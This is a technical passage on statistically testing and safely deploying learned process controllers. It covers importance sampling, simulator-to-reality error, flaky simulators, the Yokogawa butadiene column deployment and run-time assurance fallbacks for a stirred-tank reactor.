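Random runs are a slow way to measure a small failure rate. Bak and Tran's random aircraft encounters at equal altitude produced 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million, or about 11 per million. With so few collisions, the typical error of one batch is about a quarter of the estimate. Most batches at different altitudes had no collisions. For such a batch, the rule of three gives an upper bound of two per million, but collisions did exist at different altitudes.

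Importance sampling gets more information from each run. The engineer deliberately tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If $f$ is the real distribution of the conditions $x$ and $g$ the one used for testing, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed runs } i} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

For the tank, the engineer could centre the feed temperature 9 K above normal and keep its standard deviation at 2 K. About half of the runs then fail. A failure at exactly 9 K above normal counts as 0.00004 of a failure, because that temperature is that much rarer in reality than in the test. With 1,000 such runs, the typical error in the estimated failure rate is about 7% of the true rate. Ordinary random testing would need about 58 million runs to be as accurate.

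The gain is rarely this large in real plants, because this example has only one input and a known threshold. The method can also miss failures without warning. Suppose the tank also overheats after unusually cold feed, because unreacted A builds up and then reacts all at once. If this happens below −9 K, the true failure rate is twice as high. But the shifted distribution almost never produces cold feed, so the estimate stays at 3.4 per million and its calculated error still looks small. Including some ordinary random runs and shifting some tests in other directions partly guard against this.

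Adaptive stress testing helps find likely failures. It uses reinforcement learning or tree search to choose disturbances step by step, as CRLFal does, but it also lowers the reward for improbable disturbances. It therefore finds failures that could plausibly happen, whereas an ordinary search may return bizarre ones.

Suppose the feed temperature varies independently from hour to hour, again with a standard deviation of 2 K. One search finds that a single hour at 9 K above normal overheats the tank, and another finds that three hours at 5 K above normal do too. The probability density of a disturbance is proportional to $e^{-\sum d^2/8}$, where $d$ is each hour's deviation from normal in kelvin. The sum of squares is 81 for the first disturbance and 75 for the second, so the longer, milder one is about twice as likely. An engineer should probably fix the controller's response to that one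 first.

Adaptive stress testing doesn't produce a failure rate, because many individually unlikely failures can add up to a large total probability. But its results show where to centre the distribution for importance sampling.

### Part-X and its bounds of zero

Part-X is designed to draw a statistical conclusion from the search itself. It treats the score as an unknown function over a box of allowed inputs and models it with Gaussian processes, which are commonly used in Bayesian optimisation. It fits a separate Gaussian process in each region of the box because a single one fits poorly when the score jumps.

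In the yearly contest, Part-X starts with 20 simulations. It classifies a region as satisfying the requirement if even the pessimistic prediction there is above zero, and as violating it if even the optimistic prediction is below zero. Otherwise it divides the region and simulates more inputs in each part, up to 2,000 simulations in total. It keeps running some simulations in classified regions, so a classification can change. At the end, Part-X calculates the share of the box in which the fitted models predict a violation, with lower and upper 95% confidence bounds.

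Some of these bounds look impossible, because the 2026 results give an upper bound of zero for several requirements that Part-X itself had found violations of. Khandait and colleagues report the figures but decline to analyse them in depth. The same bounds had already appeared in a table by Ernst (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*.

Random search gives a rough check, because the share of uniformly drawn inputs that fail estimates the same quantity. The last column of this table is calculated from the contest's averages and assumes each unsuccessful trial used all 1,500 simulations. All rows are for fixed-format inputs.

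| Requirement | Part-X: trials with a violation | Part-X: bounds on failing share | Random search: violations and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold second gear for 2.5 s (AT52) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 10 in 741 (1.3%) |
| All gaps between five cars above 7.5 (CCx) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 6 in about 8,400 (0.07%) |
| Fuel controller in power mode (AFC33) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 in 15,000 |
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.06% | 0 in 15,000 |
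| Hold first gear for 2.5 s | 10 of 10 | 22% to 59% | 10 in 205 (4.9%) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays under 3,000 rpm | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 20% | 10 in 4,722 (0.2%) |

For the second-gear requirement and the five cars, random search found violations far too often for the true share to be zero. In the last two rows, Part-X's lower bound is well above the rate that random search observed, so the bounds can be too high as well as too low. Part of the mismatch on the transmission may come from the inputs, because the fixed format requires only that they change at most every five seconds, and two teams could choose different numbers of steps. The format for the five cars sets the number of steps at exactly 20, so that row is the clearest contradiction.

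Nobody has published an explanation. The fitted surface may dip below zero only in a tiny area around each violation that Part-X found. Part-X evaluates its models at random points, which could all miss such an area. The stepped gear scores are also hard to model.

The fuel controller's bound of zero may be nearly right as an estimate of how much of the input box fails, since 15,000 random simulations found no violation. Yet two other tools found violations in all ten trials, one of them with its first simulation each time, and the contest's checker confirmed the results. The violations probably lie in a thin slice at the edge of the box, perhaps at the lowest engine speeds, where the hand-written hint for ATheNA directs its search. A requirement can be false even when the failing share is close to zero, and an operator who always runs the engine at that edge would meet the failure constantly.

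The contest also includes an F-16 fighter that must recover automatically without hitting the ground. Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, while four other tools found one in every trial. Those violations don't clearly refute the bound, because the set-up may have changed since 2022. When the bound first appeared that year, the only other tool with a result for the F-16 had found no violation either. The checker doesn't cover this model, and Khandait and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had run random search on it.

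Part-X's bound therefore holds only if the system is deterministic, the score is continuous within each region, and the fitted models describe the score well, including between the simulated inputs. The bound applies to one box and one input format. It limits the share of the box's volume that fails, which equals the failure rate only if all inputs in the box are equally likely in operation. The contest results give good reason to doubt the fitted models in particular, so a Part-X bound should not go into a safety argument without a check against fresh random runs.

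Part-X may be more useful for showing where more tests are needed. Pedrielli and colleagues suggest using it to evaluate tests from other tools. For example, an engineer could give it the runs from a failed CMA-ES search on the tank, see which regions are still unclassified, and run the next simulations there.

### What to write after a search that found nothing

Suppose the engineer has finished repairing the tank's network and has run two separate sets of tests, again with invented numbers. A fair summary could read:

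In 3,000 independent simulated runs of 30 hours each, the tank never exceeded 380 K. Feed temperatures and concentrations followed the plant's records for the past two years. Under those conditions, the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.1% per run (95% confidence). Thirty CMA-ES searches of 500 simulations each, which could change the feed once every six hours, also found no violation. The highest temperature they reached was 379.2 K.

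The summary leaves the 15,000 search runs out of the failure rate, because including them would have given an impressive but meaningless bound of 0.017%. It gives the input format, so a reader can see that nobody searched for a one-hour slug of hot feed. It also gives the highest temperature, which is only 0.8 K below the limit. That margin should worry anyone who knows how far the simulator may differ from the real tank. The engineer could not claim from these results that the controller is safe or that the search verified the requirement.

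With a bound of 0.1% per run, the tests can't exclude one overheating every three and a half years, because a tank in continuous operation completes about 292 such runs a year. Lowering the bound to one overheating per century would require about 88,000 runs without a failure, which would take about a day at one second per run. But two years of feed records contain few, if any, of the disturbances that occur once in a decade, and drawing more runs from the same records will not add them.

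## When the simulator differs from the real plant

In the searches on the repaired tank, the simulated temperature came within 0.8 K of the limit. Whether that margin is enough depends on how far the simulated temperature can be from the real one, which can't be determined by running the same simulator more times.

### Where model error comes from

For cars, tyre grip matters a lot. A car braking from 72 km/h stops in about 25 metres if the friction coefficient between tyre and road is 0.8, but needs about 41 metres if rain has lowered it to 0.5. Real sensors are also noisier than most simulated ones, because glare and dirt degrade camera images and laser scanners (lidar) return stray points.

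Reactors change as they run. Deposits build up in the cooling jacket (fouling) and slow heat transfer. With MathWorks' values for the stirred tank, keeping the concentration at its target of 2 kmol per cubic metre requires coolant at about 306 K, or about 7.5 K colder if fouling cuts heat transfer by 10%. The feed can also vary between deliveries, and catalysts lose activity with age. Small errors in the equations matter too. The activation energy $E$ is part of an exponent, so a 1% error in it changes the computed reaction rate at 373 K by about 16%.

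A rocket's fuel sloshes in the tanks and pushes the vehicle sideways, the wind changes with height, and the engine takes time to follow a new thrust command. A rocket descending at 20 metres per second falls 4 metres during an engine lag of 0.2 seconds. If the simulator leaves out that lag, the controller starts its final braking too late.

### Why a learned controller is especially exposed

Training favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, the one-number plant from the discussion of reachability has next state $x + 0.1u$, and the controller should bring $x$ to zero. The controller $u = -2x$ moves $x$ a fifth of the way to zero at each step. If the reward favours speed, training will favour $u = -10x$, which reaches zero in one step.

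Suppose the real sensor reports each value one step late and the simulator leaves out this delay. If $x$ has been at 1 for a while when the fast controller takes over, $x$ moves through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, then repeats this cycle forever. The slower controller still brings $x$ to zero. The fast controller looked better in the simulator, and this failure could not be seen in its scores there.

An engineer who tunes a PID controller by hand normally leaves a margin for such delays. A learned controller gets that margin from training only if the simulator or the reward makes it necessary. MPC also depends on a model, but engineers can read that model, and the controller starts each prediction from a new measurement. In the nine-system study, each learned reactor controller passed 36,000 simulations, but these used the training simulator and so did not test the effect of model error.

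### How much margin an error can use up

If engineers can bound the error, a short theorem tells them how much it can change the score. Suppose that every comparison in a formula sets one signal against a fixed number, as $T \le 380$ does. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the simulated run and $\mathbf{y}$ the real run under the same conditions. If every signal in $\mathbf{y}$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of its simulated value throughout the time that the formula covers, then

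$$\lvert \rho(\varphi,\mathbf{y},t) - \rho(\varphi,\mathbf{x},t)\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

The proof follows the definition of $\rho$ from the smallest parts upwards:

- A comparison such as $380 - T$ changes by exactly as much as $T$ does, so by at most $\varepsilon$.
- "Not" reverses the sign of a value, which leaves the size of the change as it was.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values. If neither has fallen by more than $\varepsilon$, the smaller one can't have fallen by more than $\varepsilon$ either, and the same reasoning applies to a rise.
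- "Or", "globally", "eventually" and "until" also only take smallest and largest values, so they can't enlarge the change.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the robustness value as approximately how far a signal can shift before the verdict on whether it meets the requirement changes.

In the running example, the worst late concentration error was 0.46 against a limit of 0.5, a margin of 0.04. If the real concentration can differ from the simulated one by 0.1, the real error could reach 0.56, so the passed test gives no assurance about the real tank. The engineer should test against a limit of 0.4 instead, which this run fails. The theorem also applies to counterexamples. A simulated run that scores −0.05 may still meet the requirement on the real tank, but one that scores below −0.1 would violate it there too.

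Temperature and concentration have different units, so each needs its own $\varepsilon$. If the temperature can be off by 1.5 K, its test limit drops to 378.5 K, and the run that peaked at 379.2 K fails. The "if" part of a requirement has to be loosened instead, so that it applies more often. For example, the earlier rule says that whenever the tank exceeds 370 K, it must return below that temperature within half an hour. With an error of 1.5 K, the test has to use 368.5 K for both the trigger and the return.

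When a requirement compares two signals, its margin can shrink by more than $\varepsilon$. If a car's safe distance grows by 1.4 metres for every metre per second of its speed, an error of 0.5 metres in the distance and 0.5 metres per second in the speed can change the margin by 1.2 metres.

### Measuring the error in closed loop

The weak point of the argument is the value of $\varepsilon$. One easy way to estimate it is to feed the coolant temperatures from old plant logs into the simulator and compare its tank temperatures with the recorded ones, but this leaves out the controller. In closed loop, a slightly different tank temperature leads to a different command, which changes the next temperature. Feedback often shrinks such differences, but it can also enlarge them, as happened with the late sensor.

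The logs also come from the old controller, which kept the tank in familiar conditions. If the learned controller runs the tank hotter or lets more of chemical A build up, the simulator will be running in conditions where nobody has compared it with the plant.

Conformance testing is a more systematic way to look for the error. Engineers give two versions of a system the same inputs and check whether the outputs agree within a stated tolerance. The two versions might be a simple and a detailed simulator, or a simulator and the real plant. A search algorithm can choose the inputs, as in falsification, but here it looks for those that produce the largest gap between the two outputs.

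The tolerance often covers time as well as value. If a temperature peak has the right height but arrives ten minutes late, a moment-by-moment comparison gives a large error. Allowing for such shifts means adjusting the time windows in the requirement. Suppose the concentration in a tank must stay near its target from hour 25 to hour 30. If the real tank can run up to half an hour ahead of or behind the simulation, the simulated concentration must stay near the target from hour 24.5 to hour 30.5.

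Few companies would let an algorithm search for the worst mismatch on a working reactor, so engineers usually have to estimate $\varepsilon$ from a small number of cautious runs. By the rule of three, even if 60 independent runs all stay within $\varepsilon$, 5% of future runs could still exceed it.

A track test in California shows that a few runs can be misleading. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a real car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the dummy. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this encounter in a digital copy of the site, and 2% violated the requirement. They then chose seven versions to run on the track.

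One of these, M3, passed in simulation with a margin of 3.35 metres. Three runs on the track gave margins of 3.86, 3.23 and −0.56 metres, the last a very near miss. That last run means $\varepsilon$ was at least 3.9 metres, whereas an engineer who had seen only the two passing runs would have put it at about half a metre.

The simulator was still useful for predicting which versions would fail on the track. The two versions that failed in simulation also failed in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision, while the five that passed in simulation failed in only 1 of 15. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Part of the mismatch arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The track tests took about eight people a full day, half for setup and half for around 25 runs.

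### Wrong physics or wrong pictures

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco replaced the parts of a simulator one at a time to find out which part causes the mismatch. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and built a matching simulation. They also tried two hybrids. In the first, the real car drove while its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added.

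They tested both a neural network that steers from camera images and a conventional system that detects obstacles with lidar. The table shows failed runs, in which the car left the track or hit something.

| Task and driving system | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
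| Obstacles on and just after a bend, lidar system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the first track, the simulator showed failures of the camera network that did not happen in reality, perhaps because the network had been trained on real images and the simulated ones looked different. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator missed every real failure. Mixed reality matched the real failure count each time, though the numbers of runs are small.

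Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The four real failures disappeared, so faulty detection had caused them. The simulated sensor's data were too clean to reproduce those detection errors.

The simulator's physics was also wrong. The real car turned more widely to the left than to the right, with average radii of 1.79 and 1.14 metres, while the simulated car's radius was about 0.98 metres in both directions. A modeller who had never driven this car would have had no reason to include the asymmetry. The balance between sensor and physics errors is probably different for the tank, where one thermometer replaces the camera and most of the error is likely to come from the physics and chemistry.

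### When the same test gives two verdicts

Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, without changing anything between runs. The number of traffic violations varied in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 produced three or more different outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, although those tests also used different driving software and scenarios.

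In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore blame the way the simulator sets up a scenario. They suspect that rounding and parallel tasks add further differences, which grow as vehicles react to each other.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated tests in five set-ups. Between 1% and 74% of tests switched between pass and fail, depending on the set-up and the requirement. In one example, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another. Running each random test several times and keeping the worst score revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running it once.

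The problem also occurs outside cars. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) covers a mobile robot and a lift dispatcher. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices.

Repeating a test also gives a minimum for $\varepsilon$. If two runs with identical inputs differ by 2 metres at some moment, at least one of them is a metre or more away from what the real car would do, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1 metre. An engineer should therefore repeat a test several times before trusting a counterexample or a narrow pass.

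### The same tests in two simulators

A second simulator can expose errors without a real vehicle. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a camera-based pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing it. A search in each simulator produced 400 dangerous scenarios, and they reran each set in the other simulator.

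Of the 229 scenarios in which the system missed the pedestrian in the PreScan simulator, only 78 (34%) gave the same result in a second simulator, Pro-SiVIC. In another 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 failures in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. A team with only PreScan might have spent most of its time on failures that Pro-SiVIC doesn't reproduce, though nobody knows which simulator was closer to reality. Scores based on distance agreed better between the simulators than the predicted time to a collision, which depends on the simulated sensor. Borg and colleagues therefore advise testers to use several simulators and to choose scores that depend little on sensor models.

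*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones for two driving systems. The simulators gave the same pass or fail result on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but most of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. Between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the system and the direction of the comparison.

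Based on the published rates, the simulators would agree about 77.5% and 67% of the time if their verdicts were unrelated, so the fast simulator's verdict was hardly better than a guess. In six searches for failures when another car cuts in, the fast simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each.

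Sorokin and colleagues address this by training a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on each scenario. If the classifier predicts agreement, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. This method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same amount of time. But it is a poor basis for claiming that a controller is safe. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the motorway driving scenarios failed in the detailed one.

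*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends checking at least the final list of failures in a second simulator. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence when the controller passes a test, because both simulators can contain the same error. For example, if two models of the tank take their reaction rate from the same handbook and that rate is wrong, they can agree with each other and both be wrong.

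### Changing the plant on purpose

Ordinary falsification varies the inputs and leaves the plant alone. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, whose authors include three researchers at Toyota, adds a search over the plant itself. A list of numbers $\delta$ describes how the plant deviates from its normal state $\delta_0$, for example through a heavier car or a biased sensor. The aim is to find the smallest deviation that lets the controller violate its requirement:

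$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta - \delta_0 \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_{\text{runs}}\ \rho(\varphi, \text{run of the plant with } \delta) < 0$$

The outer search chooses a deviation, and the inner search looks for the worst run with that deviation. The inner search continues even after it finds a violation, because the outer search uses the lowest score to choose the next deviation. Small deviations matter most because they are the most likely to occur.

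The team compared conventional and learned controllers by varying two properties of each plant. They tried 300 random deviations per controller and another 300 chosen by CMA-ES. Distances in the table are relative to the range of deviations the team allowed. The largest deviation in the study that led to a violation had a distance of 0.71.

| Plant | Controller | Random deviations that led to a violation | Smallest violating deviation found |
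|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | PID | 9% | 0.38 |
| | learned (DQN) | 22% | 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | conventional (LQR) | 24% | 0.03 |
| | learned (PPO) | 33% | 0.03 |
| Cruise control | MPC | 0.3% | 0.64 |
| | learned (SAC) | 18% | 0.11 |
| Water tank | PID | 36% | 0.06 |
| | learned (TD3) | 30% | 0.30 |

The clearest difference is in cruise control, where the MPC controller failed only near the edge of the permitted range. In the water tank, against the trend, the PID controller failed after a much smaller change than the learned one. Neither fuel controller failed within the range of sensor errors that Toyota specified. As in the nine-system study, each learned result comes from a single trained network.

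Maps of the scores showed that as the plant moved away from its normal state, the conventional controllers' scores often declined gradually, while the learned controllers' tended to drop abruptly. This difference may matter more, because a gradual decline gives engineers a warning before the limit. If the drop is abrupt, a controller can have a comfortable margin on the simulated plant and fail on one that is only slightly different.

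For the tank, the deviations could be in the jacket's heat transfer and the activation energy. If the search found that a 12% loss of heat transfer is enough to break the 380 K limit, the engineer could ask the operators how much the jacket fouls between cleanings. They might then clean it earlier or retrain the network.

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to training. Each training run uses a slightly different plant, for example one with 70% to 100% of the normal heat transfer and a sensor delay of zero to two steps. A policy that works only with one exact set of values gets a low average reward. In the one-number plant, occasional delays would be enough to make $u = -10x$ a poor choice.

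Randomisation protects only against errors in the parameters that the engineers thought to vary. Varying the heat transfer, for example, does not prepare a network for a side reaction that the equations leave out. Training also maximises average performance, so the policy may perform badly under a rare combination of conditions, such as a badly fouled jacket with unusually hot feed. If the ranges are very wide, the network may become too cautious to be useful. After randomised training, engineers should therefore search for deviations that cause failure, including some somewhat outside the training ranges. In the Toyota study, two learned car controllers came from a training method chosen for its robustness, but about 30% of random deviations still made them fail.

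### Judging a simulator's credibility

Organisations that rely on simulation have published criteria for judging it. Under NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, engineers rate several factors from 0 to 4, including verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the results match reality), the quality of the input data, and how well the engineers understand the uncertainty in the results. The United Nations guidelines for assessing automated driving cover a simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

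Both frameworks rate a simulator for a stated use. A tank model that predicts the steady temperature to within 0.2 K may be adequate for planning production but not for testing a limit on brief temperature spikes. A good rating doesn't supply a value for $\varepsilon$, which has to come from measurements.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call for formal reasoning about how closely simulated and real outcomes align, and offer a first example. The tank shows why this matters. Its real failure rate can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the share of runs that pass in simulation but fail in reality. The 3,000 random runs from the previous section put the simulated failure rate below 0.1%. Suppose the engineer then repeats 30 randomly chosen runs on the real tank and every verdict matches. By the rule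 of three, this only puts the share of runs that pass in simulation but fail in reality below 10%. The bound on the real failure rate is therefore about 10%, and a million more simulations would barely lower it.

The engineer can learn more from the same 30 runs by comparing temperatures instead of verdicts. If the real and simulated temperatures never differ by more than 0.3 K and the simulated margin is 5 K, a hidden failure would need an error more than 16 times as large as any seen so far. This does not rule out a failure, because the M3 case shows that such an outlier can happen. The engineer can make one less likely by adding real runs close to the hardest conditions that are safe to try, and by recording the simulator's predictions beforehand so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the result.

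## Moving a controller from the simulator into operation

Few learned controllers have been used in working plants, and most of those took over in stages. The most complete public record of a staged takeover is from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a learned controller has operated the valves since 2022.

### A butadiene column in Japan

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until 2022. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production manager at ENEOS. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. PID control and the plant's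 more advanced methods had not solved the problem, so reinforcement learning replaced manual work.

The supplier, Yokogawa, used a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) dates the project from August 2020 to February 2022. It went through four stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the controller in it.
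2. Engineers ran the trained controller on past operating data to see whether its commands were stable and what it did when problems occurred. They repeated this with live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with the commands. If a command was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
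4. The controller then set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms stayed active, and so did the interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action or shut equipment down when a condition is not met. Operators could switch the controller off at any time, and the companies had planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

The second stage can't show how the controller's errors build up, because the column keeps following the operators' commands. Manual entry partly closes the loop, since each accepted command affects the next reading. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, the controller would make about 17,500 in six months. But the operators didn't enter the ones they distrusted, so nobody could observe their effects. The share of recommendations that operators still rejected in the last month would be a useful measure of readiness, though neither company appears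 to have published it.

The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Engineers then modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and the field test resumed with the same controller for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. A footnote gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving may not apply to all the steam the column uses. By 2026, according to Sakura, the controller had been in operation for more than four years without problems related to the model.

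All these results come from the operator and the vendor, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. None of the accounts describes testing against a formal specification, such as scoring runs against an STL formula, searching for counterexamples or attempting a proof. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says the team checked the model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability, and that existing interlocks and other safety functions kept the plant safe.

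The operating time is also evidence, and the rule of three shows roughly how much. After 35 days without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one every 12 days (95% confidence). Four years without a problem lower that bound to one every 16 months, if problems occur independently and at a constant rate. That is a good record for a production controller but far too little evidence for a safety system. ENEOS did not use the controller as a safety system, and Sakura said the AI model was "never the only safety barrier".

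The column was also a sensible place to start. People had run it by hand for years, so trained operators could always take over, and the 15 minutes between adjustments left time to notice a mistake. Even so, a typical deployment takes one to two years, according to a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

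### A monitor and a fallback controller

Where a mistake can do damage within seconds, an operator is too slow and the fallback has to be automatic. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the signals during operation, and a simpler controller takes over when the plant gets too close to violating a requirement. Engineers then have to show that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work, which is easier if all three are simple, but they don't have to prove anything about the learned controller.

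A monitor that checks only the STL formula detects a violation of $\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(T \le 380)$ only once the tank is already too hot. Formulas with deadlines have a similar problem. The levitating magnet has two seconds to return to its tolerance, and the monitor can't detect a violation until they are over. If the fallback needs half a second to bring the magnet back, the monitor has to time the two seconds and switch to the fallback after 1.5 seconds at the latest.

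A better test is whether the fallback could still rescue the plant from its present state. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a general way to compute this. The monitor repeatedly simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now. Let $\mathbf{x}_b(\theta)$ be the simulated state after the fallback has been in control for a time $\theta$, and let $H$ be how far ahead the monitor looks. The margin is

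$$h_I = \min\Big\{\,h_b\big(\mathbf{x}_b(H)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le H} h\big(\mathbf{x}_b(\theta)\big)\Big\}$$

For the tank, $h$ is $380 - T$. The function $h_b$ is zero or more in a small region where the fallback can keep the tank safe indefinitely. If $h_I$ is zero or more, the fallback can keep the tank within its limit and bring it to that region in time. The inner minimum is the robustness value of "globally, at most 380 K", computed for a predicted run. The simulation has to start from the tank's full state, including the concentration of A, which the monitor would have to estimate because the tank has only a thermometer.

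A simple design switches completely to the fallback when $h_I$ gets close to zero. Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands instead:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the fallback takes effect. Suppose the network commands coolant at 306 K, the fallback commands 273 K, and $\beta$ is 1 per kelvin. With a margin of 4 K, the blended command is 305.4 K, so the network is almost fully in control. With a margin of 1 K it is 293.9 K, and with no margin it is 273 K. The blend avoids a sudden jump, but it changes the network's commands slightly even when nothing is wrong.

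### When the tank has to switch

The simplest monitor for the tank uses a single temperature threshold. Let $r$ be the fastest rise in temperature that the engineers expect, $d$ the delay before full cooling starts, $s$ the further rise after that, and $e$ the thermometer's error. The fallback has to take over at

$$T_{\text{switch}} = 380 - r\,d - s - e$$

Suppose the tank can warm by 8 K per hour. The thermometer's readings lag by three minutes, the monitor checks them once a minute, and the jacket takes 11 minutes to reach its coldest setting. These delays add up to 15 minutes, during which the tank can warm by 2 K. If simulations of the fallback show a further rise of at most 1 K and the thermometer can be off by 0.5 K, the threshold is $380 - 2 - 1 - 0.5 = 376.5$ K.

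With MathWorks' values, the tank runs at about 373 K when it holds its target concentration, so the temperature can rise only 3.5 K before the fallback takes over. The simulated run that peaked at 377.5 K would now trigger the fallback, although it never broke the limit. Operators who see too many unnecessary takeovers like this may raise the threshold or disable the monitor. A delay of 30 minutes would lower the threshold to 374.5 K and make unnecessary takeovers much more common.

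The monitor could use the measured rate of rise instead of the worst case. If the tank is warming by only 2 K per hour, it can safely reach 378 K before the switch. But a rate calculated from two readings 15 minutes apart, each off by up to 0.5 K, can be wrong by up to 4 K per hour.

The calculation also assumes that the fallback has enough cooling power. Lowering the coolant temperature by 1 K reduces the tank's rate of warming by 0.3 K per hour. Coolant at about 306 K holds the tank at its target, and the coldest coolant is 273 K, so the fallback can reduce the rate by about 10 K per hour. This is only slightly more than the 8 K per hour of warming it may have to stop.

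If deposits in the jacket cut heat transfer by 10%, this reserve shrinks to about 7 K per hour, and the same fallback may no longer stop the same rise. If they cut it by 30%, less than 1 K per hour is left. A lower threshold would help little, because the cooling is too weak. The engineer should track how cold the coolant has to be in steady operation and plan a cleaning before the reserve runs out. A separate interlock that closes the feed would still work with a fouled jacket, though the reactant A already in the tank would keep reacting for a while.

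### How switching can fail

A sound network and a conventional controller can still make a bad combination. After comparing the two kinds of controller on nine plants, Song and colleagues built hybrids for four of them. One type of hybrid switched by scenario, for example by using one controller to recover from large errors and the other to hold the plant steady. Another type picked a controller at random, either every second or every 0.1 seconds. The last type averaged the two commands. These are the results for the reactor, with the number of trials out of 30 in which each search found a violation:

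| Reactor controller | GNM | CMA-ES | SA | SOAR | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (MPC) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 98% |
| Learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hybrid, switched by scenario | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 21% |
| Hybrid, random every 1 s | 22 | 20 | 18 | 30 | 75% |
| Hybrid, random every 0.1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hybrid, average of both commands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Song and colleagues explain that random switching at long intervals can make the control logic inconsistent. For instance, after a switch away from the MPC controller, the next controller does not carry out the rest of the MPC controller's plan. One second in the benchmark probably stands for one hour in MathWorks' equations, which is how long the tank takes to exchange its contents. An hour under the wrong controller at a bad time can do a lot of harm. Switches every 0.1 seconds, or six minutes on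 that scale, are probably too fast for the tank to follow, so it responds to roughly the average of the two commands. That would explain why the hybrid that switches this often did about as well as averaging.

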